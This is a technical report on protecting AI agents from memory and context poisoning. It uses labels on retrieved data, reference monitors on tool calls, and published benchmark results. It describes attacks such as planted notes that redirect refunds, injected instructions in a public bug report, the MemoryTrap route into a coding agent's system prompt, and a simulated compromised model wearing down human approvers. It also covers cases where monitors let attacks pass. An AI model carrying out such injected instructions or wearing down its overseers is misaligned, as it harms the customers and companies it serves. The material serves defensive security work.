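MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS separates attacks on a tool from attacks on the data the tool returns. The entry *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers attackers who compromise the tool itself, for example by changing its parameters or redirecting its output. The entry *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers attackers who place false or malicious content where an uncompromised tool will retrieve it.

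Reviewing the search tool's code gives the company reason to believe that the tool returns stored text unaltered, but not that the text is true. The text is only as reliable as the people who could write to the store. For example, the search tool was working correctly when it returned the planted note about Acme's refunds.

A company can sometimes rely on a tool's output for a particular value. *Agenra* lets an application designate a lookup, such as the address field in a company directory, as the authoritative source for an email's recipient. That reliance applies only to that field and that use. In Acme's account record, the bank account field could be authoritative for payments while a free-text remark in the same record is not. If an attacker changes the address in the directory, the application will still use it and get the wrong recipient.

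### Six fields for each item

The table shows a possible record for one context item, the account number that the billing agent saved to memory before Acme changed banks.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source and writers | Where the item came from and who could have written or changed it | Acme's account record; billing staff |
| Owner and tenant | Who decides how others may use it, and which customer's data it belongs with | Billing department; Acme |
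| Time and version | When somebody last confirmed it, and against which version of the source | March 3; version 6 |
| Confidentiality | Who may receive it | Billing staff and Acme's finance users |
| Permitted purpose | Which tasks may use it | Payments to Acme |
| Parent items | What the agent or software derived it from | Acme's account record, version 6 |

The first field lists everyone who could have written the item, because a stated author is easy to fake. For example, anyone could have written a document that has Acme's letterhead but arrived through a public upload form.

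The owner and the tenant can differ. The sales team's remarks belong with Acme's data because they must never reach Birch, but the sales team owns them and decides whether Acme may see them.

The useful date is when somebody last checked the fact against its source, not when the agent saved the entry.

The record of an item's parents has to go back more than one step. In *Agenra*'s running example, an agent may send only the public part of a private report, so a rule requires the email's text to come from a function that selects the public fields. But an attacker's text also satisfies this rule if the agent first runs it through that function. A second rule, which restricts what goes into the function, prevents this. The software also has to track each item by its own identifier, because two items with identical wording may have different origins.

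### Why one "trusted" flag is not enough

*Agenra*'s labels include a trust flag, which records that somebody declared the origin trusted but doesn't prove that the content is correct. With only this flag, the billing agent's software would probably trust the old account number, which came from the company's own database. It would also trust Birch's invoice, which the company issued, and the remarks, which its employees wrote. The flag would mark only the planted note as untrusted. It could also lead the software to reject correct content, such as a genuine email from Acme about its new bank, because anyone can send an email.

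Replacing the flag with a score doesn't solve this. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, sketches a trust score for the saved messages of his own health-tracking agent. Each message starts at 1 unless the software sets another value, and after d days the score has fallen to

e^(−0.01d)

The agent stops seeing a message when its score drops below 0.5, which takes 69 days, but a message that a person has verified stays no matter how old it is. If the billing agent used this sketch with its default values, it would drop a correct but unverified account number after ten weeks, keep one that somebody verified just before Acme changed banks, and admit a note that an attacker planted yesterday. Velida hasn't built the score and doesn't consider it critical for an application with one user.

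### How labels combine

When a model summarizes several items, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. In *Agenra*, a label consists of a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C (such as "credentials") and a trust flag t. Two labels combine as follows:

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

The result has the higher of the two sensitivity levels and every category from either input. It counts as trusted only if both inputs are trusted.

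The same reasoning gives rules for the rest of the record. For an item y derived from x₁, …, xₙ:

integrity(y) = the lowest integrity(xᵢ)

confirmed(y) = the earliest confirmed(xᵢ)

recipients(y) = recipients(x₁) ∩ … ∩ recipients(xₙ)

purposes(y) = purposes(x₁) ∩ … ∩ purposes(xₙ)

tenants(y) = tenants(x₁) ∪ … ∪ tenants(xₙ)

Integrity here means how well the company controls who could write the item. A summary takes the earliest confirmation date among its inputs, so it is no fresher than the input confirmed longest ago. A summary that draws on both Acme's and Birch's data has two tenants, and the software shouldn't use it for either.

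| Item | Integrity | Last confirmed | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's account record | High | Today | Staff |
| A memory entry about Acme's billing contact | High | March 3 | Staff and Acme |
| A document from the public upload form | Low | Never | Staff and Acme |
| A summary of all three | Low | Never | Staff |

Without the uploaded document, the summary would have high integrity and count as confirmed on March 3, even if the agent wrote it today.

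These rules give the most permissive label a summary can have, but a company may have to give some summaries a stricter label than any of their inputs had. A model can misread accurate documents, and facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. For example, a department's average salary reveals one person's pay if the reader also knows that the department has one employee.

### Who may raise a label

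Raising a label means giving an item higher integrity, a wider audience or a later confirmation date than the combination rules allow. The system needs a way to do this, because otherwise the billing agent could never tell a customer anything from an internal record.

Ordinary code can raise a label if the company knows exactly what the code does. In *Agenra*, a function that selects public fields may mark its result as public, while the original report stays confidential. The code's behavior has to justify the new label, because relabeling text doesn't remove secrets from it.

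A check against an authoritative source can also justify a higher label. If the account number in an uploaded document matches the current account record, the software can use the number for payment, but the rest of the document remains untrusted.

A person can raise a label too, but only on matters within their authority. A sales manager can release a remark about a discount but can't confirm Acme's bank account. Software can enforce those limits, but it can't ensure that the person decides well. *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and that the agent hasn't already used it, but relies on the reviewer's judgment.

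When a language model rewrites or summarizes text, the result must not get a higher trust label than the original. The model reads the text it rewrites, so a planted note can influence how the model describes it. A summary may also omit signs that would make a reader suspicious, such as an unknown sender, without adding any evidence that the text's claims are true.

Many agents still treat rewritten text as more reliable. The security company Snyk says developers often assume that memory contains cleaned or distilled information. In its fictional example, an attacker gets a false price into an AI travel agent's memory. A second agent, used for analytics, reads the entry and uses the price as a baseline in its reports, which makes the original error harder to find.

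Software can also raise a text's trust label by putting the text in a more trusted place. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's Claude Code. If a developer copied a malicious project and approved installing its software packages, an attacker could write to the agent's persistent memory. Claude Code then included that memory in the system prompt, the instructions a model generally gives the most weight, so the attacker's text could affect later sessions and unrelated projects. Version 2.1.50 stopped putting user memories in the system prompt, which closed the route Cisco had found.

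Letting a model make a label stricter is much safer than letting it loosen one. If the model flags an uploaded document as suspicious or a remark as private, the software can restrict the item until someone reviews it. A mistaken restriction inconveniences people, but it doesn't send money to a stranger.

### Checks when writing, reading and acting

The software should create the record when the agent or a user writes to a store. The item's route, writer and tenant are available then and may be hard to reconstruct later. Amazon Web Services warns developers against checking only what arrives through the public interface. Content also enters memory through tool outputs, messages from other agents and consolidation, in which software merges or condenses older entries. The software should also screen doubtful entries when they are written.

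When the software reads an item into the context, it should compare the item's record with the current session. It can exclude items that belong to another tenant, as retrieval gating does, or that don't serve the current task. It can also replace a stored fact if the source has a newer version. The software should keep the labels for the remaining items itself, where the model can't change them.

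When the agent acts, the software should compare each argument's label with what that argument requires. A payee's label must show high integrity, a current version and the right tenant. The body of an email can contain text from almost anywhere, as long as the recipient is allowed to see it.

Zhang and colleagues define the check at the point of use formally. If Φ(e) is the set of conditions for a particular use e, then

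valid(e) ⟺ φ(e) is true for every condition φ in Φ(e)

They also require Φ(e) to contain at least one condition. Otherwise, a use would count as valid because nobody had written a check for it. If the software lacks the evidence to tell whether a condition holds, it should refuse the action or rebuild the information from its source.

A company needs all three checks because different information is available at each one. When the agent saves Acme's account number, nobody can know that Acme will change banks. When the account record enters the context, it may not be clear that the agent will later email Acme. By the time the agent acts, Birch's invoice may already have influenced its decision.

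### The four refunds with labels

| Version | What the record would show | Missing field | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note | Anyone could have written it, and nobody has confirmed it. | Source and writers | When acting: the payee must come from the account record. |
| Closed account | The number came from version 6 of the account record, which is now at version 7. | Time and version | When reading, and again when acting |
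| Birch's invoice | The invoice is genuine and current, but its tenant is Birch. | Tenant | When reading |
| Internal notes | The remarks are genuine, current and about Acme, but they are for staff to use in sales planning. | Confidentiality and permitted purpose | When acting: the email goes to a customer. |

Parent items show which later entries depend on version 6 of the account record, such as a note about the refund to the closed account, but they don't explain any of these first errors.

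Even a complete record can't show that a fact is true. If a billing clerk mistypes Acme's new account number, the wrong number will still have high integrity, the right tenant and today's date in the record.

### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025. The sixth, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning, which OWASP (2025) describes as poisoning that changes an agent's behavior long after the initial interaction.

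Velida quotes nine guidelines from the entry, which cover much of the record. They include source attribution, separate storage areas for tenants, access that depends on the task, shorter retention of sensitive data and expiry of unverified memories. Another is to avoid automatically feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory, which is close to the rule that rewriting must not raise a label. But none of the quoted guidelines covers how to label a summary of mixed sources. They include expiry as a way to limit poisoning, so they don't directly address an account number that was correct when stored but is now out of date.

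OWASP covers the other failures in more than one entry. PointGuard AI, which sells agent security software, says in *OWASP ASI06* that leaks between tenants in a shared search index also fall under ASI06. Oversharing fits better in OWASP's separate list for language model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that that list's 2026 edition ranks disclosure of sensitive information second, after prompt injection, and has separate entries for exposure of hidden context and weaknesses in embeddings. OWASP (2026) says the new edition also expands its mappings to the agent list, ATLAS and NIST's frameworks.

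MITRE's ATLAS classifies what attackers do. Its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry covers manipulating an agent's context to change its behavior persistently, through either its memory or a conversation thread. Its *Thread* entry adds that poisoning a shared thread can affect several users. These definitions all assume an attacker, so they don't cover a customer who changes banks or a search that returns Birch's invoice by accident. D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defenses, doesn't yet link context poisoning to any defense.

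NIST, the US standards institute, offers less guidance on agents so far. It plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls, through "overlays," or guidelines for particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. The only draft on the page is an outline for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. NIST renamed the project on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence."

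The planned approach has broad industry support. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews responses to NIST's request for comments on agent security. Almost all respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Until an overlay for agents appears, companies will have to combine OWASP's advice with their own labeling rules.

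### The cost of labels

Labeling every document by hand would be impractical for most companies. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system that labels tools instead. Each tool has a high or low confidentiality level for what it reads and another for what it writes. A gateway between the agent and its tools tracks the level of the whole session. In the paper's case study, an agent reads a public bug report on GitHub that contains planted instructions to collect information from the user's private projects. SAMOS blocks the agent from reading those projects because the session already contains public text.

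Developers still have to label the tools manually, and Ntousakis acknowledges that two levels may be too few. If a single tool reads both public and private projects, developers have to split it or have it return a label with each result. The rule in the case study would presumably also stop a developer who needs private code to solve a publicly reported problem.

Labeling each source is a reasonable compromise. The billing agent might read from only five or six sources, and ordinary software can fill in most of the record. The login supplies the tenant, the database supplies the time and version, and the route into the store determines who could have written the item. Employees then have to set recipients and purposes only for each source or each field of a customer record, not for each document. The links to parent items take little space. A million entries with 20 parents each need about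 320 megabytes at 16 bytes per identifier.

Changing the software is likely to cost more than storing the labels. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an article from an industry foundation, notes that agents keep state in conversation logs, files, checkpoints and collections of extracted facts, with no single architecture for all of them. Each transfer between these stores has to preserve the label. Some of the necessary software is already available. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that records the type of source behind a memory entry and can restore earlier versions of the memory. The tool's benchmark contains only 40 attack texts, too few to show how well it would work in practice.

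CaMeL, a research system that tracks data as it moves between an agent's tools, still looks far from widespread adoption. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, no mainstream agent product has adopted its approach. Sophos, a security company, advises customers to assume that attackers will compromise the model and to limit the damage with controls outside it.

### Old data without labels

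Most companies already have years of documents and memory entries without labels. The software shouldn't trust an item just because its label is missing, but excluding everything old would leave the agent with little to use. The right default depends on which label is missing. If the tenant is unknown, the item should stay out of retrieval, because any use could expose it to the wrong customer. If only the writers are unknown, the agent could still use the item as background when answering an employee, but not to decide whom to pay.

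A script can often recover part of the record from the storage system, such as the account that uploaded a file, its folder and the date it was last changed. Old summaries are harder to label because nobody recorded which items they were based on. The company can delete them or have the agent rewrite them from labeled sources. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends purging stored memory that is no longer needed, partly to prevent agents from reusing tool outputs from earlier sessions. The company can leave everything else unlabeled until an agent tries to use an item for something that requires a label.

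### When everything becomes untrusted

The combination rules can only lower integrity, so untrusted labels accumulate. Suppose a share u of all items is untrusted and each summary draws on n items chosen at random. The chance that a summary is still trusted is

(1 − u)ⁿ

With u = 5% and n = 10, about 60% of summaries remain trusted. If the agent then summarizes ten of those summaries, which together depend on 100 original items, the chance that the new summary remains trusted falls to 0.6%. When nearly every item carries a warning, the software can't use the warning to choose between them.

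The company can slow this down by labeling each value separately. *Agenra* gives each tool result an identifier, which the agent uses in later calls, and the software fetches the stored value. In the billing agent's case, the payee could go directly from Acme's account record to the refund tool and keep its high integrity, even if the context also contained an untrusted document. The agent could still summarize that document freely, because a summary for an employee doesn't need as much integrity as a payee. Returning to the original records instead of summarizing older summaries would also help.

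Labels on individual values miss some of the influence that untrusted text has on the agent's decisions. For example, a forged receipt for a second payment could lead to a refund in which every argument is labeled as trusted. To catch this, the refund tool would also have to require evidence of the second payment, such as an entry in the company's own bank records.

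## How well do checks on individual tool calls contain bad context?

Labels on retrieved text and stored state give no protection until software compares them with what the agent is about to do. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, does this by checking every tool call against a policy before the call runs. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force.

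### How a monitor decides when the model is wrong

Suppose the billing agent has read the planted note and proposes a $400 refund to the stranger's account. The monitor receives the tool's name and arguments, finds the rule for refunds and fetches the account number on Acme's current record. That number differs from the one in the call, so the monitor refuses the call. The check doesn't use the note or the model's reasons for the payment, so a note that persuades the model doesn't change which calls the monitor accepts.

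Checking individual tool calls works only if every call passes through the monitor and the agent can't edit the rules. The monitor also needs to get its facts from a source the attacker can't write to, and the software has to run exactly the call that the monitor checked.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a fully compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library, with several variations of each argument. The test used 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools that change settings on industrial equipment. The researchers also ran the tasks on two small open models, with 156 attacks for each combination of model and defense. They compared an allowlist, a weaker and a stronger argument check, and a task-bound monitor, which permits only the specific actions a task needs and stops confidential data from leaving.

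| Defense | Attack success, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, simulated compromised model | Severe actions in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool allowlist | 42% | 67% | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 62% | 8% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 8% | 23% | 0% |

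The simple and hardened checks did equally well against the two real models because those attacks used fixed arguments. Their results differed when the simulated attacker varied the arguments. For example, a simple check that an address ends with the company's domain may also accept a longer domain with the same ending. A company that tests its monitor only with standard attacks could miss this difference.

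The task-bound monitor didn't reduce the share of attack-free tasks that the agents completed. With the larger model, the agent completed 99% with or without the monitor. With the smaller model, completion rose from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked unauthorized calls that the model made by mistake.

The attack success rates are low partly because the task-bound monitor's permissions match the list that the researchers used to define an authorized action. On both real models, all the attacks that still succeeded belonged to one task, in which planted text led the agent to put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write.

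### Rules derived from the user's request

A company can't write a separate policy by hand for every request, so some systems derive one automatically. ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues designed, does so in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, an isolated model turns the user's request into permissions. It sees only the request and tool descriptions that the company has reviewed.
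2. Each permission names a tool, its effect (such as a payment or a deletion), the allowed source of each sensitive argument and the number of uses. An argument may have to match the request or a trusted record, or come from a particular tool's output in the current session.
3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the permissions.
4. If no permission covers the call, another isolated model reviews whether the task needs it. If it approves, ToolFence adds a narrow permission, and the agent has to propose the call again.

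The code allows a call only if

right stage of the task ∧ right tool and effect ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0

where ∧ means "and." ToolFence reserves a use before the call runs. If the payment system doesn't answer, the use stays reserved until someone finds out what happened, so a timeout can't lead to a second $400 refund.

Effect-level authorization checks a call's tool and effect, and argument-level authorization also checks its argument values. On a benchmark that combined injected text with poisoned memory, ToolFence held the attack success rate to 5.1% with Llama 3.3-70B, compared with 24.0% without the checks on argument values.

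*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes SARA, which starts with a contract listing the effects the user has permitted and their scope, such as who may receive a report, without trying to predict which tools the agent will need. During the task, SARA keeps two records. The first lists actions that outside text has proposed. An isolated model identifies these by examining each tool result without the rest of the conversation. The second lists the results of calls that SARA allowed and that ran successfully.

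Once any outside text has proposed an action, SARA reviews every later call that has a side effect. The call must fit the contract, follow from earlier authorized steps and have an acceptable source for each argument. If an email tells the agent to forward a report to a stranger, SARA won't accept the stranger's address just because it later appears in the results of an authorized search. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports that removing this rule raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 0.06% to 0.65%, and that removing the final check on arguments raised it to 2.49%.

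Both systems depend on language models to interpret the request and to handle cases that the initial rules don't settle. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful step look necessary. ToolFence's reviewer may then grant too broad a permission, even if the code that enforces permissions works correctly.

### A written policy over a sequence of calls

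With *Agenra*, developers write the policy themselves, and the monitor tracks what has happened during the task. In its main example, an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report, once. The monitor handles the task as follows:

1. The agent reads the confidential report and runs the approved function that selects its public fields.
2. The agent looks up Alice in the company directory, and the monitor stores her address from the designated field.
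3. The agent proposes an email. The monitor checks that the text came from the approved function, that the recipient matches the stored address and that the agent has one send left.
4. The monitor uses up that send before the email goes out.

The monitor blocks sending the full report or sending the public version to another address. It also blocks a retry after an error, because the first email might have arrived anyway. The user and the application must both permit each effect, and each has a separate counter, so if the user allows two sends and the application allows one, the agent can send one.

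A policy that governs a sequence of calls can have flaws that checking each call separately would not reveal. Suppose an agent has a list of two permissions, the first for one refund to Birch and the second for one refund to Acme, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. A developer then extends the first permission to cover either customer. If the agent refunds Acme first, it uses up the extended permission, and the monitor then blocks the legitimate refund to Birch because the remaining permission covers only Acme. The agent could also make a harmful second refund to Acme.

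*Agenra* includes a tool that looks for policy changes that would block existing work. Of 51 changes that its designers wrote, the tool approved all 21 that kept existing sequences of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved change can still be unsafe. For instance, allowing a second email to Alice keeps every old sequence working but breaks the limit of one email.

### Tracking data from its source to an argument

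CaMeL, a research system from 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts, which would handle Acme's refund like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the payee and pays the refund.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values that the program asks for.
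3. Software called an interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Planted text can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it, but it can still make the second model extract a false account number. A policy that requires payees to come from Acme's account record would reject that number, because its tag shows that it came from an uploaded document.

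*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected prompt can still make the agent put sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message, but CaMeL can also check where the data came from. The paper warns that CaMeL's programs are based on Python, which has features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about data flow, and suggests a more restricted language.

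FIDES, also from 2025, tracks confidentiality and integrity labels inside the planner, the part of the agent that chooses tool calls. According to Ntousakis, it can keep selected tool outputs out of the agent's memory and check that results have the expected structure. The planner can then work without reading every piece of untrusted text.

SAMOS labels whole tools and sessions, so it wouldn't detect a wrong account number in an otherwise permitted payment. Ntousakis assumes that the tools behave correctly and reports no attack success rate or delay for his GitHub case study.

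### Security, completed tasks and delay

ToolFence and SARA are designed for similar attackers, who can put text into tool results but can't change the user's request or the monitor. Li and colleagues also let the attacker write tool descriptions. Both research teams compared their own system with CaMeL. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Only results in the same row are comparable, since the rows use different tasks, attacks or models.

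| Benchmark and model | No defense | Designers' own system | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2%; 66.3% | ToolFence: 0%; 64.3% | 0%; 43.1% |
| ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2%; 71.5% | ToolFence: 4.2%; 67.2% | 10.4%; 45.3% |
| MCPTox, Qwen3-max | 38.1%; 67.2% | ToolFence: 6.1%; 65.4% | 12.3%; 44.4% |
| AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3%; 62.4% | ToolFence: 29.4%; 61.1% | 35.2%; 40.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8%; 72.5% | SARA: 0.1%; 66.7% | 0.1%; 40.9% |
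| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1%; 65.0% | SARA: 0.2%; 56.0% | 0.1%; 25.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3%; 87.7% | SARA: 0.6%; 81.2% | 0.3%; 71.7% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.9%; 79.0% | SARA: 0.6%; 67.1% | 0.2%; 49.4% |

ASB covers injected text and poisoned memory, and MCPTox covers malicious tool descriptions. AgentDyn's tasks depend heavily on information the agent discovers while doing them.

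CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but its agents completed far fewer tasks. This seems to conflict with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which reports comparable task performance for CaMeL. Aljumaily and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any of the data. Task completion fell by 16 percentage points with Gemini on AgentDojo and by 32 with GPT-4o-mini. The designers of competing systems measured these drops, so an independent test would be more convincing.

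SARA also reduced task completion more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, and the drop was even larger with some open models. With Llama 3.3-70B, for example, completion on AgentDyn fell from 51.5% to 38.3%. When SARA refuses a call, it gives the agent a reason, but the agent has to find another way to finish the task, and weaker models are worse at this. A weak model can also make a defense look good. Llama 3.1-8B without SARA had an attack success rate of only 4.0% on AgentDojo, largely because it often failed before it could carry out the attacker's instructions.

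Li and colleagues measured delay on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max. The average was 6.3 seconds without a defense, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. The SARA paper reports token counts instead, measured with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDojo, SARA used 1.9 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.1 times as many input tokens and about five times as many output tokens, so its slowdown may vary a good deal between installations.

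None of these tests involved a person approving calls. ToolFence's reviewer is a model, and it handled an average of 0.9 requests per task on ASB with Llama 3.3-70B. Having a model judge every call took 3.6 times as long as running the undefended agent, compared with 1.8 times for ToolFence, and let through slightly more attacks (7.0% compared with 5.1%).

*Agenra* provides much less evidence from live agents. It uses its own report-delivery task to compare the Agenra guard with a hand-written guard and with no guard. Without a guard, planted text made the models Qwen and Hermes send the full report in 15 of 20 runs and 1 of 20 runs, respectively. Either guard reduced both figures to zero. All five runs without an attack succeeded in every set-up. Under attack, Qwen delivered the correct report in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard, so blocking the harmful email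 didn't help the agents complete their task.

In separate trials with newer Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show any benefit from one. In a separate timing test, the monitor took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds to process workflows of three to five calls, plus about 22 milliseconds to register each task. The live trials didn't use approvals.

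### A bank account that appears only on a new invoice

Suppose the software company also uses the agent to pay its own bills. Delta, a new cleaning contractor, sends its first invoice, for $1,200, and an employee tells the agent to pay it. The company has no earlier record of Delta's bank account, so its only source for the account number is the invoice, which an outsider wrote. The invoice may be genuine, or an attacker may have forged it.

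ToolFence would probably allow the payment. The employee chose the invoice as the source, so ToolFence can require the payment to go to the account number on it. This protects Delta if another email supplies a different number, but it doesn't show that the invoice is real.

SARA's decision could depend on the invoice's wording. If the account number appears only as a detail, SARA can treat it as ordinary data from an authorized step. If the invoice includes a request such as "please transfer $1,200 to this account," as genuine invoices often do, SARA may record the number as part of an action that outside text proposed. It would then reject the number unless the employee had also supplied it.

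With *Agenra* and CaMeL, the decision depends on the policy. If the policy allows payees only from a supplier register, Agenra has no approved account for Delta, and the agent can't pay. CaMeL would tag the number with the invoice as its source, and a policy function could refuse it for that reason. A developer could allow invoices as a source of payees, but that would allow forged invoices too.

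The company can respond in three ways:

| Response | If the invoice is genuine | If the invoice is forged | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the payment | Delta goes unpaid until an employee steps in. | The company loses nothing. | Unfinished tasks |
| Look up the account in a trusted register | The agent pays once Delta is on the register. | The payment fails, unless the false account is already on the register. | Keeping the register correct |
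| Ask a person to approve | The agent pays after the approval. | The payment fails only if the person discovers the forgery. | Employees' time and attention |

Refusal is safe in each case, but as a general rule it reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* measured this effect by removing SARA's record of authorized results, which left it with much less basis for accepting values found during a task. Task completion under attack fell from 63% to 53% on AgentDojo and from 55% to 42% on AgentDyn. The attack success rate was already below 0.2%, so it had little room to improve. ToolFence showed the same pattern when Li and colleagues removed its ability to add permissions during a task.

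A *trusted register* works well for repeat payments, because the company has to verify each supplier only once. It can't help with Delta's first invoice until somebody adds Delta. That person shouldn't copy the account number from the invoice, because if the invoice is fraudulent, the register will then list a false account as trusted.

*Human approval* is useful only if the person has better evidence than the agent. An employee who sees only the invoice and an "approve" button has no more evidence than the model did. Calling Delta on a number from the signed contract would provide independent evidence. Each approval should also cover only one exact call. In *Agenra*, a change to the content or the recipient requires a new approval, and the software marks an approval as used before the call runs, so the agent can't reuse it if the call fails.

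People also become careless when the software asks too often. Li and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic for the observation that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this effect with a reviewer who catches a harmful call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

In this formula, L is the average number of harmless requests per task, and k is the number of the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With 0.57 harmless requests per task, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful calls at first, but only about 36% after ten earlier attempts. The formula is an assumption, not a measurement of real reviewers.

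In the simulation, human approval without a monitor gave no protection against the compromised model, which kept sending requests until the person approved a severe action. When the software refused every request after the first in a run, the share of runs with a severe action fell from 100% to 17%. The task-bound monitor, placed before the person, stopped all severe actions by itself. The person then reviewed some of the less severe calls, mainly those made after the agent had read untrusted text. This review reduced the attack success rate from 23% to 9% and required 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

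For Delta, the company could therefore have the agent refuse at first and open a request to add Delta to the register. Once an employee has confirmed the account by phone, the agent can pay this invoice and later ones without asking again, as long as the register stays up to date.

### What can pass every check

**A false value can come from a trusted source.** If an attacker changes Acme's account record, the attacker's number will match it. *Agenra* leaves the company to protect such records. The user's own request can also contain a false value. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, ToolFence wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from a task in which the user gave the attacker's account number and said it belonged to a "new landlord." They call this an intrinsic limitation of checking where a value came from, because the user did supply the number.

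**A policy may lack a necessary rule.** The original policy for Alice's report required the email's text to be public but didn't require it to come from the report. When the designers replayed calls from their live trials, this policy allowed five emails with the wrong text. Adding a rule about the text's origin blocked all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways to order the steps. *Agenra* can't infer a rule that its developers left out. It also relies on them to list everything a tool does. In another test, a tool with an incomplete list carried out a deletion that the policy didn't cover.

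Harm rises faster as more rules are missing. Aljumaily and colleagues removed rules at random in a simulation and scored the harm from 0 to 10. The compromised model caused an average harm of 0.69 with the full policy, 1.62 when each rule was present 80% of the time, and 5.32 when each was present 40% of the time. Human review reduced the harm at each of these levels but couldn't replace the missing rules.

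**An outdated label can still pass a check.** A monitor that relies on a stored label won't detect that Acme changed banks after someone confirmed the old account, unless it also compares versions. Some designs limit the problem. ToolFence can require a payee to come from a lookup in the current session, so an account number from the agent's memory wouldn't qualify on its own. SARA clears its permissions when a task ends. In *Agenra*, the agent can repeat an address lookup before sending if the policy allows it, and a different result cancels the permission for the rest of the task.

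**An agent can carry out a harmful decision using only authorized values.** In the forged-receipt refund, a policy that only requires the agent to search the bank records before it pays doesn't establish that the second payment exists. Similarly, the agent in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests was allowed to write the false report. They argue that stricter checks on tool-call arguments can't remove this risk, and recommend human review of content when the agent has read untrusted text.

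ToolFence's highest attack success rate in the table, 29.4% on AgentLAB, also partly reflects such decisions. Those attacks put misleading options in several records, so the harmful step looked like a normal part of the work. Li and colleagues suggest adding input filters and specially trained models, though they didn't test the combination. Besides decisions based only on retrieved facts, SARA's designers exclude requests that tell the agent to do whatever a document says, because such requests let the document's author decide what the agent does.

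### Failures that need an earlier check

Bad context can do damage before the agent makes a tool call that a monitor could refuse. Once the search has returned Birch's invoice, the model may describe it to Acme's user. In many agents, that answer isn't a tool call, so a monitor that covers only tools doesn't check it. *Agenra* requires protected answers to go through the monitor too, but filtering the search by tenant prevents the problem earlier.

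The labels in CaMeL or FIDES can restrict an email derived from the sales team's remarks about Acme, but a monitor that checks only the recipient would miss the leak. Without such labels, the company has to limit the fields the account tool returns.

Blocking one payment to a false account leaves the poisoned memory entry in place, so memories also need to be checked when they are written. A monitor on tool calls can't always do this, because a separate program may write memories without making a tool call.

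With the forged receipt, ordinary software could search the bank's records for two matching payments before the agent decides that a refund is due.
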